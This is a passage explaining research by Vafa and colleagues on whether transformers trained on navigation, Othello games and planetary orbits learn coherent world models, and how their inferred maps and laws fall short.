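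When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the maps implied by the networks' directions, they found streets that do not exist, including some that would have to pass over other streets. The errors also affected navigation, and detours on just 1 per cent of turns cut the share of successful journeys from almost all to about two thirds.

The difference between the training sets matters because random journeys include places and turns that a sensible driver would avoid, so training on them penalises errors that shortest routes never expose. The same contrast appeared in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on the tests and one trained on championship games did not. Championship games are better examples of play, but they cover far fewer of the possible positions.

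In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked what a network carries over to a new task. They trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted their positions accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have done this easily. But the formula that best fitted its predicted forces bore little resemblance to Newton's law of gravity, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network could extend orbits without deriving them from a single law.

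Vafa, Chang and colleagues also further trained Othello networks to reconstruct the board. When these networks got the board wrong, the board they produced often allowed the same legal moves as the real one. They were grouping positions by which moves could come next, much as the parcel robot sorts by destination and ignores colour. Because their original task was to predict legal moves, they could treat such boards as the same with little effect on their next prediction, even though the boards might call for different predictions several moves later.
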